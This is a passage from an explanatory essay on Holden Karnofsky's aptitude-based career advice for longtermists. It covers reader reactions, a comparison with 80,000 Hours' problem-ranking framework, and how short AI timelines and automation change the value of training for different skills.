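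Karnofsky said he regretted this. He had written about longtermism because he was working on it and thought career choice was probably most difficult there. He suspected that much of the advice applied more widely but didn't want to claim that it did, and a list for all of effective altruism would have been harder to write without obvious gaps. He added a link to this explanation near the top of the post.

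The same reader objected that the post had no real discussion of founding a company to make money, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy existed only because people had become very rich and given their money away. Karnofsky had mentioned startups mainly as a way to learn. He conceded that he should have been clearer about their other benefits, and the post now mentions philanthropy as one of them.

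Another commenter questioned Karnofsky's view that founders should have a burning desire to create a particular organization. Charity Entrepreneurship, a program that helps people start charities, seemed to have produced more successes than one would expect if that were true. The commenter hadn't studied the results closely, but thought the rule might not apply when a good program supplies the ideas, selects the founders carefully and trains them. This would matter to someone with the skills to run an organization but no idea for one.

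Readers also proposed new aptitudes. One reader suggested negotiation, including understanding what each side wants and finding settlements that both can accept. None of Karnofsky's aptitudes centers on these skills. The reader imagined an AI company in 2050 that is close to a breakthrough but needs 10 to 100 times its current resources, and must deal with investors, rival companies and the American and Chinese governments. Karnofsky liked the idea, but he had tried to list aptitudes that people could test early and build a career on. He thought negotiation usually develops later, as people advance in organizations or politics.

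Another reader suggested adding teaching and training, with milestones ranging from explaining things well to friends to teaching a course with more than 50 participants. A second reader agreed that it deserved a mention. The proposed test at every step was positive feedback, which is a weaker measure than whether the students learned anything. The first reader seemed to recognize this, since they listed measuring learning among a teacher's skills.

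One commenter wrote that the blogger Scott Alexander seemed to be doing about the same thing as eight years earlier, and asked how a researcher's career develops, which the post had left vague. Karnofsky answered that a year of full-time work can show "signs of life", but that reaching one's potential could take much longer. He said many researchers learn to handle vaguer and more important questions, and some learn to train others. But he expected some to have their best ideas early, and he didn't think research was the aptitude most likely to offer steady advancement.

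### Later uses of the post

Organizers soon began to use the post as teaching material. *Intro to career choice* (Lizka, 2022) put it first in a reading list on the Forum, which also includes Ben West's warning about comparative advantage and an article by Wiblin urging people to consider a wider range of jobs and problems. BlueDot Impact offered an audio version for its AI Safety Fundamentals course. Others made exercises from the post, including one that takes 45 to 60 minutes.

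Volunteers translated Karnofsky's post into Italian and Japanese in 2023. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours released *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, a podcast compilation of 16 former guests. It opens with Karnofsky's advice, in a segment titled "just kicking ass at whatever".

More than 40 later posts on the Forum and its sister site LessWrong link to Karnofsky's original, counting reposts and translations. They include guides to careers in AI alignment, advice for university groups and an October 2025 index, *Every Forum Post on EA Career Choice & Job Search*. A link isn't always an endorsement, and one of these posts has a title asking whether young effective altruists should really focus on career capital. But the teaching materials show that people who advise beginners still thought the post was worth sharing.

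### How much the testimony can show

The commenters were self-selected, and most were already involved enough in effective altruism to read a long post about longtermist careers. People who followed the advice without success and drifted away from the movement would be unlikely to report back, and those now busy with good jobs after following it might not report back either.

Daniel imagined how the post would have helped him if he had read it earlier, and the reader further along in a career described lessons learned without it. Only two commenters described how the post affected their own choices. One was the reader who thought it had hurt his plans. The other was considering several careers, saw that they fell under organization building, and decided to search more widely. These accounts show that the post can lead people to broaden their search or give them an excuse to stay with their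 current plans, but they can't show which is more common.

No published study appears to compare people who followed Karnofsky's advice with similar people who didn't. Researchers could run one by randomly giving people seeking career advice either his post or a guide that tells them to choose a cause first. Within two or three years, the researchers could see whether his readers had tried more kinds of work, received clearer feedback or dropped poor fits sooner. Measuring impact would take much longer. Karnofsky says it takes at least five years to become excellent, and even someone who started the day the post appeared would only recently have passed that mark.

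## How the advice compares with ranking problems first

Nobody has tested Karnofsky's advice against problem ranking, but 80,000 Hours has published its reasoning in enough detail to compare the two approaches. On its current list of pressing problems, 80,000 Hours says its most important advice for people who want their careers to do a lot of good is to work on a very pressing problem. Karnofsky usually asks beginners to first work out what they could be good at.

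### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

The organization compares problems on three factors. Scale is how much solving the whole problem would improve the world. Neglectedness depends on how many people and how much money already go to the problem, and it matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve.

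80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each factor a number. Suppose that solving a problem would save a billion years of healthy life annually, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. The 1,000 newcomers would save 10 million years annually, or 10,000 each. Scores rise by two points for every factor of ten, so people can add them instead of multiplying.

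80,000 Hours believes the gaps between problems are smaller than those scores suggest. The scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but a very high score may be a mistake, and work on an unpromising problem can turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. The organization is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their scores differ by four points, which is a factor of 100. It treats a difference of three points or less as a close call, even though three points is a factor of about 30.

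80,000 Hours still says that extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable than extra work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries. Its guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains how a factor of 100 could arise. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than poor people in rich countries, so money should go about 20 times as far in helping them. Picking the best health programs might multiply the benefit by another five. The guide then argues on longtermist grounds that preventing existential risks could do even more good. The current list puts AI systems that escape human control first, followed by people using AI to seize power and by catastrophic pandemics. Global health and climate change come last.

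These figures conflict with Karnofsky's advice less than they seem to. The factor of 100 separates the top problems from the causes most people choose, and he was writing for longtermists, who had mostly ruled those causes out. The figures matter more for someone whose aptitude never transfers to a top problem, since she could spend her whole career on work that 80,000 Hours considers a hundredth as valuable.

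### Where personal fit comes in

The framework lets a person add up to four points for fit. Someone who couldn't motivate herself to work on the problem, or has no relevant skills, gets zero. A reasonable fit gets two, and a possible world leader in the field gets four. Four points is a factor of 100, so an exceptional fit can cancel out a gap between problems that 80,000 Hours would otherwise be confident about. The organization accepts that a better fit may give someone 100 times the impact, and that she may therefore do more good on a less pressing problem. It wants most of its readers to aim for the top problems, but not every reader, partly because each extra person adds less as a field fills up.

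In *How to find the right career for you*, 80,000 Hours treats fit as a multiplier on a job's average impact and says it would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it. Its older article *Personal fit* says fit is often the most important factor once someone has identified some promising paths. Karnofsky could agree with nearly all of this. The difference is that 80,000 Hours shortlists careers by the problems they address, then uses fit to choose among them.

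The two also give different advice on judging fit. Karnofsky thinks people should usually follow their instincts about what to try next. 80,000 Hours warns against going with one's gut, and cites a meta-analysis of the tests that employers use to select staff. Structured interviews predicted job performance best, with a correlation of .42. The correlation was .24 for a match between the candidate's interests and the job, and .19 for unstructured interviews, which 80,000 Hours considers the closest thing to gut feeling. If interview scores and job performance follow bell curves, someone in the top half on a structured interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half at the job, compared with about 56% for an unstructured interview.

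Neither number would justify much confidence about a career in advance, which supports both sides' advice to try things and see. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the quickest tests. Someone might read for a few hours, talk to people in the field, do a project lasting one to four weeks, and only then commit to an internship or a degree. Karnofsky's tests mostly take a year or more. A reader could sensibly use the quick tests to drop bad options and Karnofsky's milestones to judge the one she picks.

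### How far the two sides disagree

A Forum user who had talked with newcomers to effective altruism noticed that many used "personal fit" to defend plans they already had. They had studied climate change or gender equality and felt motivated to work on it, so they concluded that their fit was excellent and that this work was the best thing they could do. The user thought they had probably overestimated their fit, underestimated how much careers differ in impact, or mistaken devotion to one cause for a wish to do the most good. The user advised people to identify high-impact options first and consider their fit second.

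One commenter agreed that some people need this advice but thought others need the opposite, and linked to Karnofsky's post. The commenter had in mind especially people who are unsure which causes matter most, or who could work on the top causes only in roles where they would be easily replaced. Another pointed out that a crowded field like climate change may have more good openings for an ordinary graduate. This is a drawback of choosing neglected problems, because a field with few funders also has few jobs.

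The newcomers were attached to a cause, so they weren't really following Karnofsky, who asks whether someone is good at a kind of work. Caring about the climate is not evidence that a person can manage a project. People can misuse his advice in a similar way by overrating their own talents, but he tells them to check their judgment against promotions and colleagues' opinions.

After Karnofsky's post appeared, a reader asked 80,000 Hours whether it disagreed with him. A staff member agreed with the "vast majority" of what he said about which talents to develop, and guessed that he gives personal fit more weight. They also thought 80,000 Hours' career categories were too broad and that its list of top paths often overshadowed them, and could imagine adapting some of Karnofsky's material. The organization now publishes a list of skills that are useful on many problems, with advice on judging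 one's fit for each.

Karnofsky made concessions too. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called his view "a weighted average". He would tell someone to play basketball if she would be the NBA's most valuable player but would barely finish a PhD in AI. In almost every other case, he would send her into AI research. He would prefer that she take an AI job over another exciting offer, even if the AI job was somewhat less exciting. He would advise her to turn it down only if it was dull, taught her little and didn't put her among great colleagues.

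Karnofsky also thought that cause should become the main consideration once someone is very good at her work, is happy to keep doing it and has stopped improving much. At that point he tells her, "You should work on AI," and he said that he then probably sounds a lot more like 80,000 Hours. He had ranked the problems himself, and doubted that looking for a cause bigger than AI was worth much effort.

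The two approaches differ most in their practical advice to people who are still improving. When candidates asked Karnofsky whether to join Open Philanthropy, he told them to ignore its impact and go wherever they would have great colleagues, feel energetic and learn a lot, even if that was a technology company. 80,000 Hours would advise them to consider impact too. Wiblin said that some readers who could already have become AI safety researchers had gone into consulting instead, because 80,000 Hours articles had persuaded them to build career capital. Karnofsky generally agreed that people in that position should take the research job. But he would still advise someone who loved statistics to go into it, because it might make her a better AI researcher later.

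### Karnofsky's later advice

As AI jobs multiplied, Karnofsky began to recommend them more directly. In February 2023 he published a list of them, including safety research, information security, government, politics and forecasting, and described the skills each one needs. He still thought it was bad to rush into a mediocre fit, and that people should, if necessary, stay out of AI while they build skills and wait for a great fit.

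In January 2024, Karnofsky wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that concrete openings were becoming easier to find. He listed jobs at the UK's AI Safety Institute, at AI companies and at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, along with fellowships that lead into American policy work. Many of the openings suited people who knew little about AI. Software engineers were especially in demand, and he expected project management and research experience to be useful too. These aptitudes were on his 2021 list, so the openings are some evidence that it had become easier to use them in AI work, although he didn't say how many applicants were accepted.

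Karnofsky went further in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview released in October 2025. He said there is probably a way to help AI go well with whatever skills someone has, and he called it "insane" for interested listeners not to have even looked for a job in the field.

Karnofsky considered AI probably the most important thing to work on, though with more doubt than most people in the field have. He didn't think it beat other causes "by orders and orders of magnitude", partly because AI work can easily backfire. He thought a typical project might be only slightly more likely to help than to hurt. He also thought doing anything well brings unexpected benefits. People had told him it was crazy to build GiveWell if he understood AI, yet he believes its success ended up helping AI safety. He wouldn't want someone to give up an incredible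 opportunity in global poverty or animal welfare for mediocre AI work that they disliked. He was much less patient with other speculative long-term work, such as science projects that might be useful in 50 years. He thought anyone willing to accept that much uncertainty should just work on AI.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and his 2024 post disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. By the 2025 interview he worked at Anthropic himself, and he told Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party" and that he didn't think everyone interested in AI safety should work there. These interests are a reason to be cautious about his case for joining AI companies, including in ordinary legal and business roles. They don't explain his view that other causes remain competitive, which gives people a reason to stay out of the industry.

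### What changes if time is short

80,000 Hours has changed its advice too. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AGI. It also simplified its problem list by removing entries such as building effective altruism, which are ways of helping with other problems and were hard to compare with them (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025).

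Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, about his new version of its career guide. Todd was shocked to hear from forecasters with strong records that AI might have a 10% chance of beginning to automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd thought automation could produce about five years of progress in one year, leaving people little time to prepare. Anthropic has a stake in the subject, but Todd had heard similar views from people at other AI companies.

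Todd plans around three scenarios, in which very powerful AI arrives within a few years, during the 2030s, or after a long plateau. He doesn't think everyone should bet on the first, because a new graduate can do much less right now than a senior official can. But he thinks people without an AI background can move into the field within months. He suggests they start with a crash course of reading, then choose between technical research, organization building, and communications or policy, which look a lot like Karnofsky's aptitudes. The next steps are to talk to people at the organizations, apply widely and complete a project to show employers. The plan also suits the kind of emergency Linch described.

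In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast from the same month, Todd said that skills and exploration count for less when time is short, because people have fewer years to use what they learn. He also counted the years after AGI arrives, since there may still be important work to do then. He thought everyone should plan over at least five to ten years.

The fewer years remain in which a person's work matters, the more training must raise her yearly output to be worth the time. Suppose H years remain, and she can either start direct work now or train for n years first. If she starts now and produces one unit a year, she produces H units in total. If she trains first, she has only H − n years left, so she must produce more than H/(H − n) units a year to come out ahead.

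| Years in which work matters | Output needed after 1 year of training | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.67 | impossible |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3 | impossible |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5 | impossible |

Four years of training is easy to justify with 20 years left, because it needs to make her only 25% more productive, but with six years left it must make her three times as productive. The decade that Karnofsky thinks excellence often takes would use up a ten-year horizon. Short training still looks worthwhile. Todd said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years. The formula gives five years after the training ends, or six in all, so a person with exactly five years left would get slightly less done by training than by starting work immediately.

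The calculation leaves out what she would learn in the direct job. If practice there raised her average output over six years by 30%, four years of training would have to make her 3.9 times as productive instead of three times. The calculation also assumes she can get the direct job. If nobody will hire her yet, she gives up very little by training.

The calculation also treats every year as equally important. If the first four of the six years held only 20% of the total importance, training would need to make her only 1.25 times as productive to make up for the lost years. She also doesn't know H. If H is equally likely to be six or 20 years, she can expect 13 useful years by starting now or nine after four years of training, so training must make her about 1.44 times as productive. The longer scenario counts for more in this average because it contains more years. If each year in the shorter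 scenario mattered three times as much, the figure would rise to about 1.73.

Forecasts are consistent with both long and short AI timelines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports when a panel expected AI to outperform even very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047. If those dates are right, there would usually be time for four years of training. But the same panel may have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing tasks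 that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster change. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortened the group's timelines. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the group's researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. A student who chose a four-year degree because of one forecast could see that forecast revised in both directions before graduating.

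### Aptitudes that AI may devalue

People who build an aptitude can still use it if they find they chose the wrong cause, but switching causes won't help if AI learns to do the same work on every problem. Some of Karnofsky's aptitudes now look safer from AI than others.

Todd expects skills to gain value if AI can't easily do them, if they make AI more useful, if society could use much more of what they produce, or if people want a human to do the work. He warns against assuming that partial automation destroys jobs. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analyzing images, and their employment has risen even as AI has become good at it.

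By these standards, organization building and political work do fairly well, because both depend on trust, persuasion and messy judgments about people. But advancing in politics can take longer than a short horizon allows. Community building also depends on personal relationships, and an organizer can start immediately.

Software engineering is harder to judge. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the ability to write code by hand is probably worth less than it was in 2021. Todd says engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever, but that could change as AI gets better at reviewing. A beginner may be better off practicing how to decide what to build and check whether it works.

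Parts of research face similar pressure, including forecasting, which was on Karnofsky's 2023 list of AI jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, AI systems were approaching the combined prediction of users on the forecasting site Metaculus, though still far behind its professional forecasters. Someone who is merely good at forecasting may have less to offer now than in 2023.

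AI also makes one of Karnofsky's tests less informative. He expected many people to find producing written work the hardest part of independent research, so managing it was evidence of fit. A beginner can now get a competent draft from an AI system in minutes. She would learn more about her fit by seeing whether she can find errors in the draft and whether people she respects think her own points are new.
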